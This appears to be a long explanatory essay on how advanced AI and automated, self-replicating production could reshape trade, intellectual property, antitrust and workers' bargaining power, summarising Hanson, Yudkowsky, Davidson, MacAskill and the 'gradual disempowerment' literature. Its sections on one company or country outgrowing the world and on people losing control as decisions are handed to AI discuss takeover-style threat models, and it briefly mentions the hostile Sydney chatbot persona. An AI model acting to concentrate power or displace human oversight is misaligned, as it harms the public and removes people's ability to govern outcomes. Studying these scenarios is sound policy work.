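Some writers expect cheap manufacturing to make countries self-sufficient. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes countries that provide their own goods and services without imports or exports. IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes Hanson's warning that once machines can do almost everything people do, wages should fall with the price of machines, and people who own no shares in them could be left destitute.

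Hanson also made the best-known argument against expecting self-sufficiency. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argues that futurists routinely underestimate how much people gain from depending on each other. Specialists who work near one another get better at their specialty, and the gains are so large that parts and materials are worth shipping around the world. New technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it does the same for connected groups, which start far ahead. For example, people could build self-sufficient colonies under the sea, but hardly anyone wants to.

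When Hanson wrote about nanofactories, manufacturing made up about 15 percent of GDP, and the machinery and buildings for it about 5 percent. Precise control of atoms would directly reduce only that 5 percent. To make the rest cheap, a single device would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors. Hanson thought this would require AI far more advanced than any available then.

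That part of the objection is weaker today. AI agents can now repair a microscope tip with little help, though they still struggle with faults they can't detect. The argument about specialization has held up better. Today's AI runs on chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make with Dutch machines. No country could produce them alone at close to the present cost. Trade would probably shift toward designs, rare elements and the most complex equipment, and countries would make more of their own bulky everyday goods.

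Wages are less secure than trade, because machines could do the specialized work that trade depends on. In principle, the worldwide division of labor could continue while employing hardly anyone. A nanofactory that made only goods would not replace most jobs. Freitas estimated that manufacturing, farming, wholesale and retail together employed about 40 percent of workers in rich countries. He expected many of those displaced to move into services, but they could do so only if machines did not take over services as well.

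### Does intellectual property survive?

David Koepsell (2011), a philosopher and lawyer, argues in *Innovation and Nanotechnology* that machines of this kind will inevitably end intellectual property. His practical argument is that patents reassured investors who had to build factories and supply chains before they could sell anything, and that this investment is no longer needed if anyone can make the product at home. He adds that the line between patents, which cover useful inventions, and copyright, which covers creative works, breaks down when a file is both a written work and a working machine. His moral argument is that using someone's idea doesn't take it away from them, while a patent stops other people from doing what they like with their own materials.

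The moral argument, if right, was just as right in 1811, so it can't show that nanotechnology calls for a new rule. The practical argument depends on the technology, and there is some evidence for it. The Netherlands had no patent law from about 1869 to 1912, and Koepsell notes that innovation continued in countries without patents. Lemley (2015), in *IP in a World Without Scarcity*, points out that creative work has flourished on the internet even though copyright owners have mostly failed to stop copying. But Dutch firms could copy inventions from countries where patents had helped pay for them, and a song costs much less to produce than a new medicine.

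Someone would still have to pay for design. Koepsell agrees that good design will stay scarce, and proposes paying for it as a service. The singer Jill Sobule raised $89,000 for an album by offering fans rewards priced from $10 to $10,000, and Nine Inch Nails took in $1.6 million for an album that people could also download free. These examples are encouraging, but both acts already had an audience. Fans seem unlikely to pay in advance for a car's crash tests or a drug's clinical trials. Governments could pay instead, but Koepsell also opposes large government research grants. If society decides that designs need legal protection, Koepsell would accept a single system based on copyright, with much shorter terms.

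Design may become cheaper too. Salil Mehra's *Competition Law for a Post-Scarcity World* reports the view that the initial costs of making software, music and video may also be falling. AI has made falling design costs far more plausible for anything a computer can test. If an AI system can design a chair for a few dollars, there is little reason to give the system's owner a monopoly over the design. Products that need trials on people would still be expensive to develop, so intellectual property protection might have to differ more between industries than it does now.

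In *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society* (2019), law professor Barton Beebe makes almost the opposite prediction to Koepsell's. He expects people to want rare things even when everything is easy to copy, because they use possessions to set themselves apart. Intellectual property law could keep things rare by restricting copying. In a 1955 American case, a company sold a $30 electric clock that looked like the $175 Atmos clock. Buyers knew it was not an Atmos, but the court stopped the sales because visitors to their homes might think it was. A Singapore appeal court later refused to protect Louis Vuitton in a similar dispute over watches. Courts applying similar trademark rules have therefore already differed on how much rarity to protect, and abundance would not settle the question.

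### Which market rules would be strained

Intellectual property would come under the most strain. A patent owner can now sue the few factories able to copy a product, but could hardly sue millions of households, or even know what they were making. Beebe describes a proposal by the law professors Deven Desai and Gerard Magliocca to limit the liability of people who print things at home and to make websites remove infringing design files on request. US copyright law already has a similar removal procedure, so the proposal would adjust existing rules. The locks that Freitas expects would instead make copying difficult again. They carry the danger Lessig saw in digital certificates, because a machine that checks every object against a list of permitted designs would also let a government decide what people may own.

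Product liability law would also need revision, because it is mostly designed for products that a business made and sold, unlike a bicycle that someone makes at home from a hobbyist's free design file. Courts could probably extend existing negligence rules to the bicycle's designer or the factory's maker, but an injured rider might find nobody able to pay.

Contract law, the rules against fraud, and ownership of land, materials and energy would work as before. Land might matter even more. Freitas expects that if houses became cheaper to build, buyers would spend much of the saving bidding up plots in the most desirable places.

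## Whether the first to automate production could dominate

Most market rules assume that several producers will go on competing. Self-reproducing production, meaning factories, robots or AI systems that can make more of themselves with little human labor, might let one producer dominate. A manufacturer that gets a better machine six months before its rivals usually earns some extra profit until they catch up. If the machine can build copies of itself, the manufacturer can use those six months to multiply its production capacity.

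### What a lead is worth

Suppose two producers start with the same equipment and grow at the same rate, but one starts earlier. The leader will have 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) times the follower's capacity. A six-month lead therefore gives it 64 times (2⁶) the follower's capacity if capacity doubles every month, but about 1.4 times (2^½) if capacity doubles every year.

A company can be ahead of one rival and still be far from dominating the world. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to double between eight and nine times to match that. For comparison, world output now doubles about every 15 years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

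| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead | Time to grow 400-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 | 130 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 8.6 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 8.6 months |
| 1 week | 67 million | 2 months |

Whether the first to automate production could dominate depends only partly on speed. As Hanson notes, the owner of the automated machines gains little if production was already cheap. The owner also needs designs for useful products, because otherwise the machines can only make more machines.

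Energy and land would limit growth quite soon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that people could use 100 times as much energy as now by collecting the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. That is enough for fewer than seven doublings of the present world economy. Much of the land also has owners, who could raise their prices as demand rose or refuse to sell.

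The result depends most on how quickly ideas spread to rivals. If rivals can copy the machine after one month instead of six, the factor of 64 falls to 2.

### The 2008 exchange

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated whether one group could outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky began by asking why nobody had used an early lead in computing to take over the world. He answered that people who improve computers still depend on outsiders. A company with better software has to buy chips and electricity, and can't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper. A group with molecular manufacturing might make its own machines and solar cells from common materials. Each improvement would then speed up the group's other work without helping anyone else.

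Yudkowsky thought self-copying factories would probably arrive in stages. A factory might make 90 percent of its own parts, and later 99 percent, while its owner still had to buy one expensive chip. By the time one country had a factory that needed nothing from outside, others might have factories that needed only simple feedstock. Even the leader would need time to design and debug anything useful.

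Yudkowsky worried more about automating the designers. If one team were the first to run working simulations of human researchers at 10,000 times human speed, it could do more than a year of research every hour, and a rival team one day behind might never catch up. He used this scenario to argue that races become less stable as competitors depend less on anyone else, though he did not expect events to follow it.

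Hanson replied that it is easy to write down a model in which growth explodes. A start-up can find plenty of equations that turn its million dollars into billions, but very few start-ups grow that much. This kind of feedback also existed before computers. For instance, cheaper transport lets makers of transport equipment specialize, which makes transport cheaper still. Hanson expected any future jump in growth to be worldwide unless new barriers stopped people from sharing what they learned. He also warned that people who expect a winner-take-all race may cause one by no longer sharing.

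Yudkowsky agreed that sharing could matter, but only for some technologies. He thought this was probably true of nanotechnology, where a group that kept its discoveries to itself could get far ahead, while groups that traded discoveries would stay roughly even. With AI, he expected sudden jumps large enough for one group to take over even if groups had traded discoveries for years. He also expected developers to build AI systems too differently for them to exchange what they had learned. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards.

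Hanson has so far been closer to the truth on this last point. Most leading AI models are variants of the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones. But Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with AI that does its own research, and AI agents have only recently begun to do much of that.

### The versions written for AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 from more chips and a factor of ten from greater efficiency. Human research effort was growing about 4 percent a year. So once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should start to grow at something like the AI rate.

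They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. They raise this to about 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

That leaves a lot of room for error, but they are measuring average progress across all fields. A century's worth of progress in mathematics and software could account for that average even if chemistry and robotics moved slowly. Anyone who wanted to dominate production would need progress in the slow fields too.

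MacAskill and Moorhouse expect manufacturing to follow, in what they call an industrial explosion. Once robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, robot factories can build more robot factories. They think output could then double every few years or even every few months. They also think peak growth could be faster, with doublings in days or weeks, because some living things copy themselves very quickly.

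*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides that transformation into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without human help, and finally atomically precise manufacturing arrives. Davidson and Rose Hadshar had set out much the same sequence in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that pace, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times as much capital as its rival. The shortest doubling times depend largely on molecular manufacturing or another technology equally far from present factories.

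Even a modest lead could become decisive, however, if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. Davidson thinks this could happen once a country can turn its output directly into more workers, in the form of robots and AI. In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so that Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, the formula gives the larger one infinite output after a finite time. Halfway to that point, their outputs are 120 and 60, and nine-tenths of the way there, they are 600 and 100. Real output can't be infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, and the size of the final gap depends on when that happens.

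The model leaves out trade. If the other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a comparable rise could give the United States about 70 percent. A leader that stopped trading would also have to recreate things that only foreigners make, such as the Dutch machines used in chip factories. Davidson thinks the leader might accept a large temporary loss if it expected to double its output soon after.

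He finds leaks a harder objection to answer, because a country that is behind can copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. British history also supports the objection. Parliament barred skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater memorized the design of the spinning machines, left in 1789, and had copies running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

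A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that leaks would slow down sharply if AI did all the research inside a data center, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That is a good argument about research, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country, so the leading country's companies would earn the most by putting their AI to work abroad. For example, Davidson expects AI systems made in the United States to teach German factories to build robots. People in Germany could then take the robots apart. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales.

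Davidson also considers whether a single company could dominate. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its own research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Suppose it also acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would grow to $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined, if it doubled every month, but only to $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Davidson called domination by one company plausible but unlikely. He later judged it somewhat more likely, reasoning that the company would by then have AI well beyond human level.

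### The AI market in 2026

So far, no AI company has pulled away from the others. If research effort grows 25-fold a year, a company six months ahead has five times its rival's effort, and one might expect the gap in results to widen. OpenAI had a clear lead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable models are some months behind.

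Old capabilities also lose their value quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. A leader can charge high prices for its newest model only briefly.

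This is fairly good evidence against a runaway leader in today's market, though it covers only released models. The leading labs have stronger ones in private, and a lab that used its best model only for its own research could be further ahead than its customers know. AI companies also still buy their chips and electricity, like the software company in Yudkowsky's example, so we can't infer from their market what would happen if one of them could make its own.

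Reaching the frontier of AI is very expensive. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. The supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company dominating each main step: Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML in the machines that print the finest features. These suppliers could strengthen a leader by selling it most of what they make. For now they sell to several rivals, which is one reason the race has stayed close. The market therefore looks like a small group of companies that keep overtaking each other and that newcomers can hardly join.

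### What monopoly law can reach

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids companies from gaining or keeping one by shutting out rivals, which the Supreme Court in 1966 distinguished from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident." European law likewise allows a company to be dominant but forbids it from abusing its position. A company that automated production first, sold better goods for less and reinvested the profits would probably break neither law.

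Companies have more reason to compete if they can keep what they win. But the case for letting them keep it depends on fairly won leads usually being temporary. The Supreme Court came close to saying this in 2004, when it wrote that the chance to charge monopoly prices, "at least for a short period", is what attracts business talent. If a lead could compound until nobody was able to catch up, it would no longer be temporary, and this case would be weaker.

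Existing law would stop many of the steps in Davidson's story. Hacking a rival is a crime. Regulators can block a merger, and courts can strike down contracts that keep a supplier from selling to anyone else. Buying a very large number of new chips at the market price is harder to challenge because it is ordinary trade.

Cases also take a long time, as the European one against Microsoft did. The US government sued Google in October 2020 over its monopoly in internet search, and the judge ruled against the company in August 2024. A company whose capacity doubled every year would have grown about 14-fold in that time. The judge objected to Google's payments for being the default search engine, not to its having the best product. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some data with competitors but declined to make it sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.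 Competition had therefore removed some of the need for a court remedy while the case was under way, as defenders of existing law would expect.

Regulators can act faster when they want to. Less than four months after opening an investigation in 2019, the European Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend some exclusive contracts, though it had not used that power for almost two decades. Courts can also make a leader share its inventions. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly settled a seven-year-old case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other companies then built more on those inventions, except in telephone equipment, where the monopoly could still keep them out.

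Existing law might cope with capacity that doubled every year if regulators used their fastest powers early. But if capacity doubled every month, it would grow 16-fold in just four months, and existing law could not reach a leader that had done nothing wrong.

### Rules for leads won fairly

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, in force since 2022, already places duties on very large platforms without proof that they have done anything wrong. For example, they may not rank their own products above a competitor's. This is the closest existing model for a rule about size, but it was designed for companies that grow at an ordinary pace. To be covered, a service must usually have had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that grew 400-fold in nine months would not meet that test. The Commission can also act against a company that is about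 to become entrenched, but the investigation is meant to take about a year.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman would go further. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they propose treating parts of the AI industry as US law has treated railways and utilities. A chip or cloud company might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or be barred from making models. Such rules would take effect before any company dominated, without a forecast of doubling times. They would have a drawback if no runaway leader ever appeared, because a company may make better chips and better models when it makes both.

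MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one company or country to control production, but it might not prevent a group of countries from doing so. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their current export controls on AI chips. A supply chain spread among those allies would make that easier.

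Hanson suggested in 2008 that rival projects buy shares in each other, so that the losers would own part of whatever the winner gained. The idea is simple and needs no new agency, but it conflicts with antitrust law. Companies that own shares in each other have less reason to compete, and US law forbids share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. The arrangement would probably need an exemption, as would agreements between AI companies to slow down.

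Resources that nobody owns yet may need rules soonest. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by capturing the rest before others do. A 1967 treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or other bodies in space, but a 2015 US law lets American companies keep what they extract there, and neither limits how much one company may take. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on property rules for these resources to begin now, while no country is far enough ahead to refuse to accept them.

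## What happens to bargaining power when human labor is not needed

Much of what workers have won from employers and governments came from the need for their labor, and a producer that could make everything with its own machines would not have that need. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. Within three days, employers offered them a 62 percent raise over six years. The law protected their right to strike, but they got the raise because nobody else could unload the ships. That right would give them very little bargaining power if the ports were fully automated.

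Some writers expect AI to weaken almost everyone's position in this way. They argue that:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
2. Advanced automation would end that need.
3. The vote, the right to strike and other formal rights may not protect people who have no other power.
4. So most people could lose their influence, and perhaps their income, without anyone repealing a single right.

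### Two versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. People deliberately influence the economy, culture and the state by voting, striking or boycotting. But the paper argues that their unplanned influence matters more, and that they have it because none of these systems can work without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for work has long been about 60 percent. Companies make coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they do useful work.

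Ordinary competition could break this link without any AI system seeking power. A company that waits for people to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. And once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes the takeover easier.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one whatever happened to its believers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and unrelated models can now play the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily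 reproduce it.

Governments have relied on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this reliance is a large part of why governments extended schooling and political rights. They also expect that people who lose influence in one area will lose it in others. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely more on the government for money, and the government would rely less on their taxes. In the milder outcome, people would be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

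Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organizations' hold on power. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools, because its revenue depends little on whether its people are educated. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes from AI companies to behave the same way. Unlike oil, AI wouldn't run out, and it could replace the workers and soldiers that an oil state still needs.

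*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. It reports that corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approached the oil figures, a government would have much less financial reason to care whether its citizens could earn a living.

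The two versions differ about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine think it will be the people who own the AI or govern the country where it runs, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people may lose control, because they have to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. If Drago and Laine are right, wider ownership and stronger democratic control could solve most of the problem. Those measures would also help if Kulveit and colleagues are right, but they might not be enough, because citizens who owned the AI companies would face the same pressure to hand decisions to AI.

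Both versions also require AI to keep improving until it can do nearly all work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted.

### Why wages could rise while labor's share falls

The simplest model of advanced automation treats a machine as a perfect substitute for a worker. Suppose human and machine labor together earn two thirds of all income, and the owners of buildings, tools and other capital get the rest. With 100 units of human labor and no machines, people earn 67 percent of income by working. If 900 units of machine labor are added, people supply a tenth of the labor and earn a tenth of the two thirds, or 6.7 percent of income. The machines' owners collect the rest of labor's share, which is 60 percent of all income.

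The human share of income falls by nine tenths, but wages don't have to fall, because total income grows. A standard formula that fits these shares is Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is other capital, and L is human and machine labor together. Each unit of labor then earns ⅔ × (K/L)^(1/3), so wages depend on the amount of other capital per worker, human or machine.

| Other capital, compared with before | Output, compared with before | Wage, compared with before | Human share of income |
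|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.6 times | 46% | 6.7% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100% | 6.7% |
| 80 times | 20 times | 200% | 6.7% |

If machine workers increase the supply of labor tenfold, wages rise only when other capital, such as buildings, grows by more than that. This is hard to achieve if companies can keep making machine workers, since they will build another one whenever it earns more than another building would. In the long run, people can't charge more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same work.

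Workers fare better in models with less extreme assumptions. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that in a competitive economy, the labor share that gives the highest wages depends only on capital per worker. A technology can therefore raise wages while lowering labor's share, or the reverse. But the paper also warns that democratic governments could become less stable if workers own little of the capital.

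### Would workers still gain from full automation?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the most careful case that they would. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, doing science and keeping order, so AI eventually does all of this, sometimes alongside people. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, doesn't hold back growth, and people may keep some of it because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

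In both kinds of work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power that would replace them. As computing power grows without limit and the number of people doesn't, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

Building enough computing power to match every human brain could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those estimates, matching eight billion brains would take between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the world has now. It would take much less if AI could do the same work with fewer operations than a brain.

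Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AI. Suppose some workers set up a zone without AI and produced things as they used to. They would earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy could not pay them less outside. The result covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose badly. It also requires that people and computing power be the only scarce resources. As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for something else, such as land. In the first row of the table, for example, people and machines share the same buildings and tools, and wages fall by more than half.

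In *Discussion* (2025), a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian object that he compares full automation with no automation. Workers already benefit from computers, and it is unclear whether moving from today's economy to full automation would leave them better off. Restrepo also assumes that markets will keep paying people what they contribute, but Thompson and colleagues point out that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change that. This second objection is more serious, because the bargaining argument is about whether such rules would survive.

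Years of rising wages would not show that workers were safe, either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simulation-inspired graph in which wages rise as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. In Restrepo's model, if AI's abilities are what limit automation, workers who can still do something AI can't may similarly earn a large premium until AI learns their last task.

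How quickly this happens depends on cost as well as ability. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper in some of them for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of AI itself has recently fallen much faster than that, but a company that automates an inspection job also has to buy cameras and rearrange its production line.

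### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, are more worried about distribution. They argue that in the past, capital and labor made each other more productive. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that could use the hammers would end this effect, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

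Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income at 0.42 and US wealth at 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots. Rich people also save more and can buy into private companies that small investors can't, so the gap would keep growing.

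In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) considers labor's share of income falling to zero an extreme case. It would happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labor forever. But people stop investing when returns get too low, and fast progress makes old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a new machine has to return 33 percent a year to be worth buying. For capital to grow without limit, returns would have to stay that high however many machines people had already built. Albrecht thinks capital's share might level off at 70 or 80 percent. He also thinks the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel want would lower wages.

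Albrecht is probably right that economists should not treat zero as the natural endpoint for labor's share of income. But if capital took 70 or 80 percent, labor would get at most half its usual share. That would be enough to change who pays for election campaigns and whose taxes a government depends on.

### Oil states

Countries with oil offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

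The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because a country may have been a dictatorship long before it found oil. They instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the data and found that oil hindered moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the revenue.

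Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also raise the possibility that the effect is limited to certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources while remaining democracies, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. If the curse did begin when governments gained control of resource revenue, that supports Drago and Laine's mechanism and suggests that who collects the profits from AI could matter as much as how large they are.

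Oil wealth affects ordinary people very differently from country to country. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in such states to rulers' fear of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

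Norway is the encouraging case. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it put the money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. However, even Norway's government still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, so oil shows only what happens when a government depends less on its people's taxes.

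### Mass armies

Military service is a second test, because technology first made governments need millions of soldiers and then removed that need. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). In the 19th century, railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies, and armies grew. In the late 20th century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made such armies less useful, and they shrank.

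People gained politically when governments needed them to fight. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to younger men who had served in the war. Scheve and Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries raised top tax rates much more when they fought mass wars, because many people thought the rich should sacrifice too. But mass armies did not guarantee political rights, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had some of the largest in history.

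By 1973 the United States no longer needed conscripts, and it ended the draft. By 1988 the top federal income tax rate had fallen from 70 percent to 28 percent, but nobody had lost the vote, and the number of democracies in the world was rising. Many other things affected taxes and democracy in those years, but the pattern suggests that formal rights can outlast the need that helped create them, while economic concessions may be easier to reverse.

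Governments that stopped needing conscripts still needed workers and taxpayers. No government has ever stopped needing its people altogether, so there is no historical evidence of how well rights would hold up if one did.

### What employment figures show so far

AI has not yet come close to removing the need for workers, and US unemployment was still low in 2026. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), examined records for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. They found no significant change in earnings or hours by 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

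Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Other changes in hiring could explain part of the decline. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence about what those agents will do.

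Labor's share of income in US businesses has fallen from a little over 60 percent around 2000 to about 54 percent in 2025. Most of the fall came before chatbots existed, and economists disagree about how much of it reflects technology rather than companies' growing market power.

Employment figures may also be a late sign of lost bargaining power. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, points out that workers can lose economic power well before they lose their jobs. An employer who can compare a worker's pay with the price of an AI system has a stronger position in the next pay negotiation, even if the worker stays.

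### Votes, pensions and the work people keep

The most direct reply to the argument is that people could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and will use it to resist political disempowerment. A majority with little income would have a strong reason to vote for a share of the gains. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), political scientists already expect workers who lose out to new technology to want more government spending and to support parties that favor redistribution. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could get easier, because the government would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work.

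Voters, however, depend on others to carry out what they choose. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still win elections but rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Veitch (2025) goes further in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that law can't restrain autonomous AI because AI agents are not legal persons and can't be motivated by punishment. This seems too strong. A dog is not a legal person either, but courts can make its owner pay when it bites someone. Veitch's argument is more convincing for AI agents that run on decentralized networks and have no owner a court can find.

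Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep influence without working. In the 2024 US election, about three quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25, and politicians are very reluctant to cut pensions. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped make older Americans so politically active by giving them income, free time and a benefit to defend. A guaranteed income might do the same for everyone else. But today's pensions depend on workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves. In a fully automated economy, the owners of machines would pay the taxes, and they might have no such expectation.

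Another reply is that some human work will stay in demand. Restrepo's supplementary jobs are one example, and Thompson and colleagues add sport, where spectators want to watch people compete. Drago and Laine answer that demand for human teachers won't help if nobody has a reason to fund schools. Their answer assumes that parents have little money and voters have little power, so it isn't separate evidence that people will lose that money and power.

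Workers could also keep their jobs but lose bargaining power. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an automated economy "we would not be missed." Musicians and waiters might earn a decent living but win little by striking, because the economy could carry on without them.

People who check AI's work might be in a stronger position. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes most tasks cheap, the time people have to verify the results becomes the main limit on growth. Someone has to confirm that a bridge design is sound and accept liability if it isn't. People who could refuse to sign off would have leverage, like the dockworkers. But Catalini and colleagues expect the number of capable checkers to shrink, because companies are automating the junior jobs where people learn and experts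 are recording their knowledge in the data that trains their replacements.

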